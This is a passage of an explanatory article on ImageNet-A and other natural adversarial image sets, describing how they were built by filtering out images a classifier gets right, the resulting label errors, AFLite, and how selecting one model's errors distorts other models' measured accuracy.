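# Natural images selected to fool image classifiers, and how they differ from uniformly sampled validation images

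## Natural adversarial images and the validation images they are compared with

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one category from a fixed list, such as "dragonfly", "candle" or "American alligator". Developers train it on labelled photographs, then test it on other labelled photographs and count how often it is right. The makers of most test sets choose photographs without regard to how any classifier labels them. A few instead gather ordinary pictures, run a classifier on them, discard those it labels correctly and keep a selection of the rest. A picture kept this way, and that people can still identify, is a natural adversarial image.

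ImageNet-A is the best-known collection of natural adversarial images. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a set of 7,500 photographs and reported that DenseNet-121, a common network at the time, classified only about 2% of them correctly. The photographs were included because similar networks had already misclassified them, so the low accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the drop comes from weaknesses of the model and how much from the way the images were selected.

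### ImageNet and its validation set

ImageNet contains over 14 million hand-labelled images in more than 20,000 categories, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Its categories follow the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. An annual contest from 2010 to 2017 used 1,000 of these categories, and the contest's version of the data is called ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-1K has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

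The organisers found candidate pictures by searching for category names and synonyms on image search engines, in several languages. They paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the object, and accepted a picture only when a convincing majority agreed. They then split the newly collected images at random between the validation and test sets. A uniformly sampled validation image is drawn at random from the 50,000 validation images, whether or not a given model classifies it correctly.

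People's judgements influenced which images entered the validation set, but classifiers' mistakes did not. The organisers encouraged workers to accept objects that were partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, but left out pictures the workers could not agree on. The validation set is therefore a sample of pictures that people found recognisable, which is narrower than a sample of all pictures. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, similarly complains that datasets of this kind favour clean, canonical views, while people with phones take unusual ones.

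Top-1 accuracy, the usual score, is the share of images on which the classifier's highest-scoring category matches the label. Each image has a single label even when it shows several objects. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. The contest therefore used top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the right label is not among the classifier's five best guesses. Under top-1 accuracy, some answers that correctly name a second object are counted as errors, and others are counted as errors because the label is wrong. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, though later estimates for the validation set are above 6%.

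According to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human. The organisers then retired the classification contest. Researchers who still wanted to tell good classifiers apart needed harder images.

### ResNet-50 and softmax confidence

A photograph could enter ImageNet-A only if ResNet-50 misclassified it. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network, which passes small learned filters across the image, layer after layer. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design. Each block of layers computes a correction $F(x)$ and adds it to the block's input $x$, giving $F(x) + x$, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

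The last layer produces 1,000 raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$, one per class. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these thousand numbers is the network's confidence in its answer. Because the numbers have to add up to one, the network cannot answer "none of these", so a picture unlike anything in the training data still gets a class and a confidence. The confidence can be very high even when the answer is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues show a photo of a candle that ResNet-50 labelled a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence.

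He and colleagues measured a top-1 error of 22.85% for ResNet-50 on the ordinary validation images, using ten crops of each picture, which comes to about 11,400 misclassified photographs out of 50,000. Here, a "standard error" means a misclassified image from the ordinary validation set, not the statistical quantity of that name. This one network has more standard errors than there are photographs in ImageNet-A. A model's mistakes are easy to find in ordinary data, and natural adversarial images differ from standard errors because someone deliberately searched for images that the model would misclassify.

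### Images altered by computation

Before ImageNet-A, "adversarial" in image classification mostly referred to altered images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a network misclassify images by adding barely perceptible perturbations, computed to maximise the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different images.

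Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a much cheaper recipe, the fast gradient sign method. Take an image $x$ with label $y$, and let $J$ be the cost that training tries to reduce for a network with parameters $\theta$. The perturbation is

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The method finds whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then moves the value by $\epsilon$ in that direction. In a demonstration on a picture of a panda, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon.

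Such tiny changes are enough because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average size $m$. Pushing every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. A colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ the score moves by about 1,050 times the average weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave enough like weighted sums for the method to work. The method raised one type of network's error rate on handwritten digits from about 1% to 89.4%, using a larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25 that left the digits legible.

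*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as the result of a small, well-crafted change to a natural example, which remains a standard meaning of the term.

### Photographs chosen because a model fails

Hendrycks and colleagues started from a broader definition in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which counts as adversarial any input that an attacker deliberately creates to make a model err. Nothing in this definition requires a perturbation. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples" and co-wrote the OpenAI article, gives the example of a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag. A leading vision model tagged it only as "material", but his family could tell it was fruit, and their top guess was apple. He counted the photograph as adversarial because he had deliberately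 looked for a strange context that would fool the model.

There is also a security reason to drop the perturbation. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, could not find a compelling example of a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable from an original. Spammers compose their images from scratch, and someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The paper also describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes that the model will misclassify a randomly drawn image. ResNet-50 has an error rate of 22.85%, so such an attacker would need between four and five draws on average.

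Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that attackers who may submit any input can pick unaltered pictures that the classifier already gets wrong. Others had discussed this threat without exploring it thoroughly. In July 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the term "natural adversarial examples" for such naturally occurring pictures and built ImageNet-A from them.

These photographs fit the definition somewhat loosely. Users of Flickr and the wildlife site iNaturalist took them for their own purposes, and only the people who assembled the set intended them to fool a classifier. Goodfellow's apple fits better in that respect, since the photographer was also the attacker.

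A more serious mismatch is that ImageNet-A contains only images that succeeded in fooling a classifier. Goodfellow insists that an adversarial example is one meant to fool a model, whether or not it does, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 1 by definition. The ResNet-50 classifiers used to select ImageNet-A's images do have an error rate of 1 on them by construction. Other models' error rates on ImageNet-A are real measurements, but it is harder to say what they measure.

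Altered and selected images also support different inferences. An altered image can be compared with its original, which the model usually classified correctly. The two differ only by the perturbation, so the perturbation caused the error. The altered image also keeps the original's label, so nobody has to check it again. A selected photograph has no such original, so someone has to check its label, and the picture alone doesn't isolate the feature that caused the error, which could be the background, the lighting, the size of the object, or several of these together. But the selected photograph is a real camera image, and a deployed classifier could well encounter a similar one.

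### Distribution shift and shortcut learning

Machine learning usually assumes that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. Distribution shift occurs when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. A score on one distribution does not necessarily hold on another. According to Gilmer and colleagues, test error is the best unbiased estimate of a model's error rate on the distribution from which the test set was drawn. ResNet-50's 22.85% therefore estimates its error rate on pictures collected the way the validation images were. Photographs taken from other websites and filtered by a classifier's mistakes form a different distribution, because both their source and the way they were selected differ.

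Distribution shift lowers a model's accuracy when the model has learned something that holds only in its training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In their example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass but then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Networks also make the reverse error, such as labeling a green hillside with no animals on it "a herd of grazing sheep".

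They also built a small demonstration in which the shortcut is known exactly. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned location instead of shape. No test with the original arrangement could have exposed this, since a rule based on shape and a rule based on location give the same answers there.

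The best argument for testing on unusual photographs is that a classifier can score well on uniformly sampled validation images while relying on many shortcuts, because those images share most of the training images' patterns, such as cows standing on grass. But the stars and moons experiment could diagnose a shortcut because the experimenters changed one known thing, whereas selecting photographs by their errors changes an unknown number of things. If a classifier mislabels a cow on a beach, it may be relying on grass to recognize cows, or the cow may just be small and out of focus.

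### Two ways of explaining a decision

Researchers have used natural adversarial images to compare methods meant to explain why a classifier errs on a clear photograph. A saliency map is an overlay that highlights the parts of the input with the most influence on the model's output. The simplest version measures how strongly the predicted class's score would respond to a small change in each pixel, which is close to the calculation behind the fast gradient sign method. Explanation by examples instead shows the user a few training images, typically ones that the network represents similarly to the input.

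Images that a model gets wrong are useful for such comparisons because its correct answers are too easy to predict. Someone who ignores the explanation and always assumes that ResNet-50 will give the true label is right on about 77% of uniformly sampled validation images, but on none of the images selected for that network's errors.

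## How the images are selected

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by adversarial filtering, which means discarding the items that a chosen model, the filter model, handles correctly. They chose classes and found photographs, filtered them using ResNet-50 as the filter model, thinned out repeated errors, and picked the final images by hand. They report how many images were left after each step for one class, dragonflies, which went from 81,413 photographs to 80.

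### Two hundred classes

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 ImageNet-1K classes with the aim of making a classifier's errors obvious, or "egregious" in their term. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle qualifies, but confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier is weak evidence against a classifier, because most people could not tell the two apart. The researchers left out rare classes such as "snow leopard", classes whose objects have changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod", very broad classes such as "spiral", and common backdrops such as "valley". They also removed some classes that tend to overlap with others, keeping "bee" but dropping "honeycomb", "bee house" and "bee eater".

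The list still includes some similar classes, such as Persian cat and lynx, or candle and jack-o'-lantern. When ResNet-50 labelled the candle a jack-o'-lantern, it therefore made a milder mistake than the ones the team had in mind.

Choosing easily distinguished classes also raises the baseline accuracy. Classifiers usually score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes, while ResNet-50 scores about 77% on all 1,000. Anyone who compares an ImageNet-A score with the 1,000-class score will underestimate the drop in accuracy.

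### The candidate pool

The team downloaded pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, relying on the labels and tags users supplied. All 81,413 dragonfly photographs came from iNaturalist. This collection is more than sixty times the size of an average ImageNet class's training set.

They needed so many because few images survive the filter. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that if they had used only the original ImageNet test set, some classes would have had no images left after the first round. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) replayed the main part of the filter on the 10,000 ImageNet validation images that belong to the 200 classes, and about 223 survived, or 2.3%. That is barely one image per class, before anyone has rejected the unclear ones. At this rate, 7,500 survivors would require about 330,000 photographs.

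The new websites supplied enough images but also changed the kind of photograph in the pool. About 11% of the dragonfly downloads survived the filter, compared with 2.3% of the images in Guo's replay. The comparison is loose, because the first figure covers one class and the second is an average over 200. Guo also used only one of the two filter networks, but adding the other could only have lowered the 2.3%, so the true gap may be wider. The iNaturalist pictures were probably harder than ImageNet's, or less reliably labelled, even before filtering. People who upload to iNaturalist photograph animals where they find them, while ImageNet's organisers kept pictures that most workers could recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues measured a large statistical distance between the finished set and ImageNet.

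### The ResNet-50 filter

The team used two versions of ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet-1K. They trained one further on the 200 chosen classes. They left the other unchanged but used only its output scores for those classes, ignoring the other 800. The two versions had similar accuracy on ordinary images of the 200 classes. An image had to fool both to be selected, which reduced the chance of selecting it because of a quirk in one version's weights.

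Each network classified ten crops of every image. The standard ten are the four corners and the centre, plus a mirror image of each. Ten-crop testing usually averages the results, but here an image was removed if either network classified any crop correctly. For each remaining image, the two networks were therefore wrong all twenty times. This guards against including images that a network misclassifies only because the usual central crop cuts off the object.

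The team also removed an image if either network gave the true class more than 15% confidence, which excludes near misses. An even split across the 200 classes would give each class 0.5%, so 15% shows that the network detected a good deal of evidence for the right answer.

Reading only 200 scores makes both rules harder to survive. Write $C$ for the set of 200 classes and $p_j$ for the confidence that the full network gives to class $j$. The restricted network's confidence in the true class $y$ is

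$$p'_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{z_j}} = \frac{p_y}{\sum_{j \in C} p_j}.$$

If the full network assigns 10% probability to the true class and 40% to all 200 classes together, the restricted network assigns the true class 25%, and the image is removed. The restriction also rules out confusion with the other 800 classes, so a network whose top prediction was one of those may now classify the image correctly.

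Guo measured how much each rule matters by switching them on and off in the replay:

| Answers allowed | 15% rule | Survivors | Share of pool | Survivors with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 classes | on | 223 | 2.3% | 24.2% |
| 200 classes | off | 327 | 3.3% | 23.9% |
| 1,000 classes | on | 676 | 6.9% | 28.1% |
| 1,000 classes | off | 989 | 10.1% | 28.0% |

Restricting the answers removes about two thirds of the survivors, and the 15% rule removes about a third.

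### Wrong labels and small objects among the survivors

The filter's most troublesome side effect, shown in the last column of the table, is that it keeps a larger share of mislabelled images than of correctly labelled ones. A network that correctly names the object in a mislabelled photograph still counts as having failed, so the filter keeps the photograph. Guo could count these cases because Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had relabelled ImageNet's validation set from scratch and found errors such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Among images of the 200 classes, 6.5% had a wrong label before filtering, compared with 24% afterwards. Guo's figures imply that the filter kept about 8.5% of the mislabelled images but only 1.9% of the correctly labelled ones.

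A better filter model raises the share of labelling errors among the selected images, because it correctly classifies, and so removes, more of the images whose labels are right. When Guo applied the same rule with AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, 14% of the remaining images had wrong labels. With a large version of BEiT v2, one of the most accurate networks in the comparison, 57% did, although only 58 images remained. Anyone repeating the ImageNet-A procedure with a current model would need to check labels even more carefully.

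The filter also favours photographs in which the object is small. Among the correctly labelled images that passed the filter in the replay, the labelled object typically covered 21% of the picture, compared with 44% for all images of the 200 classes. Using ten crops does little to correct this, because each crop still includes most of the scene. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a later set of hard images, reports that zooming in on the centre helps on ImageNet-A.

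The filter selects images that are difficult for ResNet-50 in particular, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose because it was so widely used. Other networks fail on these images only to the extent that they share ResNet-50's weaknesses.

### A limit on repeated confusions

Some errors were far more common than others. Confusions between Persian cats and lynxes were especially common, and without a limit they could have taken up a large part of ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the set to cover a wide variety of mistakes, so they ran a second round of filtering that allowed each type of confusion to appear at most 15 times.

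For dragonflies, this step cut 8,925 images to 1,452. If each image counts under a single wrong answer, ResNet-50 must have given at least 97 different wrong answers for the remaining images, because 96 answers with 15 images each would cover only 1,440. It had apparently mistaken dragonflies for about half of the other classes on the list.

The limit makes the set more varied, but it also makes ImageNet-A a poor measure of how often each mistake occurs. A confusion that arose 15 times in the pool can take up as much of the shortlist as one that arose 1,000 times. Finding out which errors a deployed classifier will make most often requires the unfiltered pool or an ordinary random sample.

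### Selection by hand

Graduate students made the final choice over several months. They looked for clear, good-quality photographs that showed an object from only one of the classes. The last requirement is difficult because many photographs contain objects from several ImageNet classes, so the students memorised the class list to help them notice a second one.

The students kept 80 of the 1,452 dragonfly photographs on the shortlist, about one in a thousand of the original downloads. Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have selected hundreds more with more time, so many acceptable photographs were left out. The selection depended partly on the students' taste, and a second team would have chosen a different 80 from the same shortlist. If the students tended to pick the more striking failures, nothing in the procedure would have corrected for it.

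The students' work seems to have removed many labelling errors. Guo had one volunteer check 200 images from the released set without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could decide on 140 of them and found the label wrong for 10% of those (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). That error rate is well below the 24% in the replay and close to the 6.5% for ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes. The comparison with the replay is indirect because the released set and the replay started from different pools.

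The estimate is also rough. The volunteer marked 60 of the 200 images as unclear, and the estimate would be 7% if all of those were correct and 37% if all were wrong. In a separate check on images with known labels, the volunteer missed 4 of 14 wrong ones, and correcting for this raises the 10% to 14%. Guo's two AI judges flagged only 4% of a larger sample, but they missed 13 of the 14 errors that the volunteer had found, so their lower figure is not very reassuring.

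Volkov and colleagues approached the question differently. They took the images on which two recent models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. On ordinary ImageNet images, checked against the new labels, the shared answer was wrong 2.57% of the time. On ImageNet-A it disagreed with the official label for 14.80% of 3,541 images. If the models are no worse on ImageNet-A, the difference must come from bad labels, which gives

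$$(0.1480 - 0.0257) \times 3{,}541 \approx 433$$

mislabelled images, or 5.8% of the 7,500. They call this a lower bound, because it leaves out images on which the models disagree. But the assumption behind it is questionable for photographs that were chosen for being difficult. Two models could well make the same mistake more often on such images, in which case some of the 433 labels are fine.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. This supports the claim that people can recognise the objects, although the students had learned the class list.

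### ImageNet-O

The same team built a companion set, ImageNet-O, to test whether a classifier's confidence drops when a picture shows none of its classes. They began with ImageNet-22K, a larger collection with about 22,000 classes, and deleted everything that belonged to ImageNet-1K. From the rest they kept images that ResNet-50 assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence, then picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. One example is a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which looks somewhat like the triceratops, an ImageNet-1K class. ImageNet-22K and ImageNet-1K were gathered in the same way, so ImageNet-O shows new subjects in the same style of photograph.

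The selection rule lets in errors here too. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 randomly chosen ImageNet-O images and found an ImageNet-1K object in 20.2% of those they could judge. Some of the supposedly new classes overlap with ImageNet-1K classes. For example, a pickle is a cucumber, and an analytical balance is a kind of scale. Other images happened to include an ImageNet-1K object somewhere in the scene. Selecting for high confidence probably adds to the problem, since a network may be confident because the object really is there. A classifier that recognises such an object then gets a lower score.

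### AFLite

AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering") is another way to make a dataset harder. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) designed it in *WINOGRANDE* for short text puzzles that ask which of two people or things a sentence refers to. They worried that people who write many such puzzles fall into habits that give away the answer. In one puzzle that AFLite removed, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A program could answer "balls" by matching two positive words, "loves" and "exciting".

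Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed the method and applied it to ImageNet. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on a small part of the data, then set that part aside. Use the network to convert every remaining item into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. Split the remaining items at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of the training part, and record its predictions for the held-out part. Repeat this with many different splits.
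3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its recorded predictions that match its label.
4. Remove a fixed number of the items with the highest scores. Items below a chosen threshold are safe.
5. Go back to step 2 with what is left. Stop when the dataset reaches a target size, or when too few items score above the threshold.

If $E(i)$ is the collection of predictions recorded for item $i$, and $y_i$ is its label, the score is

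$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{|\{\hat{y} \in E(i) : \hat{y} = y_i\}|}{|E(i)|}.$$

Only classifiers that did not train on an item contribute to its score, so a high score means that patterns in the other items were enough to predict its label.

For the text puzzles, Sakaguchi and colleagues used 64 classifiers per round, removed up to 500 items at a time, and set the threshold at 0.75. This reduced about 47,000 items to 12,282. For ImageNet, Le Bras and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B7, one of the strongest image classifiers of the time, on 20% of the training images and used it to convert each of the remaining images into 2,560 numbers. In each round, they again used 64 classifiers, trained each on 32,700 images, and removed 33,600 images. They report stopping when 40% of ImageNet was left, but their appendix gives a target size of 640,000 images, which would be half of the training set.

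Using embeddings reduces computation because the large network runs only once, and only the linear classifiers are retrained in each round. Ideally, the method would search all subsets of a given size for the one whose labels are hardest to predict from the embeddings, but there are far too many subsets. Removing the most predictable items in each round approximates this search.

Repeating the rounds matters because an item's score depends on what else is in the dataset. If most cows in the dataset stand on grass, a model can use grass to predict "cow". Removing many of those pictures makes grass a less useful cue, so the remaining pictures of cows on grass become less predictable. Le Bras and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on a dataset of sentence pairs. The language model RoBERTa scored 72.1% after a single filtering pass with one model and 62.6% after the full procedure, with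 the same number of items left in each case.

They also tested AFLite on artificial data with a planted shortcut. The points formed concentric circles, which a straight line cannot separate, and extra features revealed the class of 75% of the points. In the version with the widest gap between circles, filtering reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, which is about chance. The accuracy of a classifier that could learn curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. Filtering had removed most of the benefit of the shortcut and left the real task solvable.

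### What AFLite does to ImageNet accuracy

On ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 was the most accurate model both before and after filtering, but its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. ResNet-50's fell from 79.2% to 50.1%.

Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training images as well as the validation images, so the lower scores come from networks that trained on less data. When they trained EfficientNet-B7 on a random 40% of ImageNet instead, it scored 78.8%, so having fewer images accounts for roughly 5.6 points of the 20.9-point drop. The other 15.3 points reflect both harder validation images and an unusual training set, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

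The filtered images seem to be more informative per image than randomly chosen ones. EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A after training on the filtered 40%, compared with 8.5% after training on a random 40%. Training on all of ImageNet gave 20.6%, so including the easy images still improved the score considerably.

Le Bras and colleagues show examples of kept and removed images. The kept images of monarch butterflies include a cocoon, and the kept chickadees (small birds) appear in less typical poses. The method is supposed to preserve this variety, but it can also remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons. On the sentence pairs, human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering, which suggests that some of the removed items were simply clear and didn't rely on a shortcut.

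### Removing the easiest or keeping only the hardest

AFLite removes the most predictable items and keeps the rest, while the ImageNet-A procedure keeps only images that every classifier gets wrong. If half of the classifiers label a photograph correctly, AFLite gives it a score of 0.5 and may well keep it, but the ImageNet-A procedure discards it. This helps explain why ResNet-50 gets half of the AFLite-filtered validation images right, while DenseNet-121 gets only about 2% of ImageNet-A right.

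AFLite produces training and test sets of the same kind, so researchers can train a model on the harder data and see whether it learns something better. All its images come from the original dataset, so a fall in accuracy cannot come from a change of image source. ImageNet-A is only a test set, and its images differ from ImageNet's in source as well as difficulty, but its concentrated collection of failures is more useful for studying what goes wrong. Later test sets such as NaturalBench, which is for models that handle both images and text, also keep the items that models fail on.

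Bad labels are a greater risk when a filter keeps only the hardest images. Guo used a count by Volkov and colleagues, who found that 11.1% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. At that rate, mislabelled images can make up at most 28% of the result if a filter keeps 40% of the images, but if it keeps only 2.3%, the result could all be mislabelled. In the pool for Guo's replay, 6.5% of labels were wrong, and there were more than twice as many mislabelled images as images kept.

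## What selecting a model's errors does to measured accuracy

A filter model scores zero on the images selected for its errors, however good it is. Any other model's score depends on its overall accuracy and on how often it fails on the same images as the filter model. A better model can therefore score below a worse one if it shares more of the filter model's errors.

### A formula for the score on another model's errors

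Take a candidate pool and two classifiers, the filter model $h$ and a model $g$ that someone wants to test. Let $a_h$ and $a_g$ be their accuracies on the whole pool, and let $q$ be the share of the pool that both get right. In the simplest version of the procedure, the filter keeps every image that $h$ gets wrong, which is a share $1 - a_h$ of the pool. Model $g$ is right on a share $a_g$ of the pool, but the filter throws out $q$ of that, because $h$ was right there too. What remains is $a_g - q$, so the accuracy of $g$ on the kept images is

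$$s_g = \frac{a_g - q}{1 - a_h}.$$

As an illustration, suppose the pool has 1,000 images, of which $h$ gets 900 right and $g$ gets 920 right. The filter keeps the 100 images that $h$ gets wrong. The score of $g$ on those 100 depends entirely on $q$:

| How the errors are related | $q$ | Kept images that $g$ gets right | Score of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.828 | 92 of 100 | 92% |
| Partly shared | 0.87 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
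| Nested | 0.90 | 20 of 100 | 20% |

Errors are independent if $h$ failing on an image doesn't change the chance that $g$ fails on it. Then $q$ is $0.90 \times 0.92$, and $g$ scores as well on the kept images as on the whole pool. Errors are nested if the better model correctly classifies every image that the worse one does, plus some others. Here, $g$ would correctly classify the 900 images that $h$ does plus 20 others, and of these 920 images, only the 20 are in the test set.

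A model with 92% accuracy can therefore score 92%, 50% or 20% on the filtered test set, and someone who sees only that set cannot tell how much of the drop comes from the overlap in errors.

Now let $g$ be the filter model, with $q$ still at 0.87. The filter keeps the 80 images that $g$ gets wrong. Model $h$ classifies 30 of them correctly, so it scores 37.5%, while $g$ scores zero. The ranking has reversed, although $g$ is still two percentage points more accurate on the pool.

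Leaving the filter model out of the comparison avoids this reversal, but the ranking of the other models can still be wrong. Suppose a third classifier has an accuracy of 88%, and both it and $h$ are correct on 84% of the pool. It scores $(0.88 - 0.84)/0.10$, or 40%, on the selected images, which is twice the score of the 92% model with nested errors. It scores higher because its errors overlap less with those of $h$, perhaps because it has a different design.

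### How much the errors of real classifiers overlap

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, measured how much the errors of 66 ImageNet models overlap. For each pair, they calculated the dominance probability, which is the share of images that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. It is zero if the errors are nested. In the illustration above, it is 0.03 for partly shared errors and 0.072 for independent ones.

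The dominance probability was below 0.09 for every pair and below 0.05 for 76% of them, and it tended to shrink as the gap in accuracy grew. Real errors are therefore much closer to nested than to independent. But images that make up a small share of the pool can make up a large share of the filtered set. ResNet-50 gets about 24% of ImageNet's validation images wrong. If a weaker model is right and ResNet-50 is wrong on 5% of all validation images, the weaker model would score $0.05/0.24$, or about 21%, on a test set made from ResNet-50's errors.

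In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) used a different measure, error consistency ($\kappa$). It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Meding and colleagues trained variants of a small network, ResNet-18, changing one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the optimiser or the order of the training data. Error consistency with the original network was around 0.7 whatever they changed.

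If two models have the same accuracy $a$, the formula simplifies to

$$s_g = (1 - \kappa)\,a.$$

The networks in this experiment averaged 69% accuracy on ImageNet. With $\kappa = 0.7$, a network exactly as accurate as the filter model would therefore fall from 69% to about 21% on the images the filter model misclassified, entirely because those images were selected for the filter model's errors.

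Some images account for far more of the overlap in models' errors than others. The 13 networks that Meding and colleagues compared all got the same 48.2% of the validation images right and the same 14.3% wrong. The average network was wrong on about 31% of images, so nearly half of its errors were on images that every network got wrong. Results were similar for 11 models of very different kinds, including one trained with captions and one designed to use only small patches of the image. Allowing for one exception, they all got the same 46.0% of images right and the same 11.5% wrong.

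The researchers then removed the images at both extremes, and error consistency fell sharply, to near zero for many pairs. A test set made from one model's errors thus mixes images that nearly every model fails on with images that other models might well get right. The first kind lowers every model's score, while the second mostly lowers the scores of the filter model and any model that closely resembles it.

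### Nested errors and the knee at ResNet-50

Exactly nested errors would produce a distinctive pattern. A model weaker than $h$ gets nothing right that $h$ gets wrong, so $q = a_g$ and it scores zero. For a stronger model, $q = a_h$. Together,

$$s_g = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_g \le a_h, \\[4pt] \dfrac{a_g - a_h}{1 - a_h} & \text{if } a_g > a_h. \end{cases}$$

On a graph of filtered score against pool accuracy, this relationship is a flat line at zero up to $a_h$, the accuracy of the filter model $h$, and then rises with slope $1/(1 - a_h)$. If $h$ has 90% accuracy, each percentage point of pool accuracy above 90% adds ten points to the filtered score, and a perfect model scores 100%.

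In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found something very similar. They tested 204 ImageNet models and plotted each one's accuracy on ImageNet-A against its accuracy on ordinary validation images of the same 200 classes. The plot had a "knee" at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5% with 200 classes). Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ordinary images came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

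The formula gives a slope of 8 for a filter model with 87.5% accuracy, and 10 or more for one with at least 90%, which ordinary classifiers usually reach on these classes. The observed slope is therefore about what nested errors would produce. Taori and colleagues attribute most of the knee to the filtering. On test sets without this filtering, they saw smaller drops at first and then slow progress by later models. Because of the knee, they also had to fit separate lines on either side of ResNet-50 to estimate effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicts.

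Large gains on ImageNet-A are therefore easy to mistake for a special ability to handle unusual images. Suppose a new network is two points better than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs. If the filter model is 90% accurate and the errors are nested, that improvement alone makes the new network 20 points better on ImageNet-A.

### Where ImageNet-A departs from the formula

The derivation illustrates what selection can do, but it doesn't describe ImageNet-A exactly. For one thing, $a_h$ and $a_g$ are accuracies on the candidate pool, while Taori and colleagues plotted accuracies on ImageNet photographs. The two could differ a lot, and the difference could vary between models.

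The filter was also much stricter than the formula assumes, since one error was not enough to keep an image. The formula still works if $a_h$ stands for the share of the pool that the filter removes, and $q$ for the share that it removes and $g$ gets right, but this moves the knee. When Guo replayed most of the filter on ordinary ImageNet images, it removed 97.7% of them. If errors were nested at every level of accuracy, a model would need more than 97.7% accuracy on those images to score above zero on the rest, and the knee would be far to the right of ResNet-50. ImageNet-A's own pool was different, so nobody can say exactly where its knee would be if errors were nested. Still, it seems likely that the errors overlap heavily without being strictly nested, and that the close match in the slope is partly luck.

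More direct evidence of the strictness's effect comes from a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch and tested on ImageNet-A. It had the same design as the filter networks but different weights, so it was not guaranteed to score zero, and it scored 2.17%. If the filter had required only a single error, and if error consistency were 0.7 as it was for the ResNet-18 variants, a network with 90% accuracy would have scored $(1 - 0.7) \times 0.90$, or 27%. The comparison is rough, because the 0.7 comes from smaller networks and from all 1,000 classes, but the gap is large.

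I expect a gap in this direction, since an image that two networks misclassify twenty times in total is unlikely to have been misclassified by chance.

The strict filter therefore discards most of the images that only one network fails on and keeps those that similar networks fail on too. This weakens the objection that ImageNet-A contains only errors peculiar to one trained network. It also lowers every similar model's score further below its accuracy on the pool.

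### How the choice of filter model changes rankings
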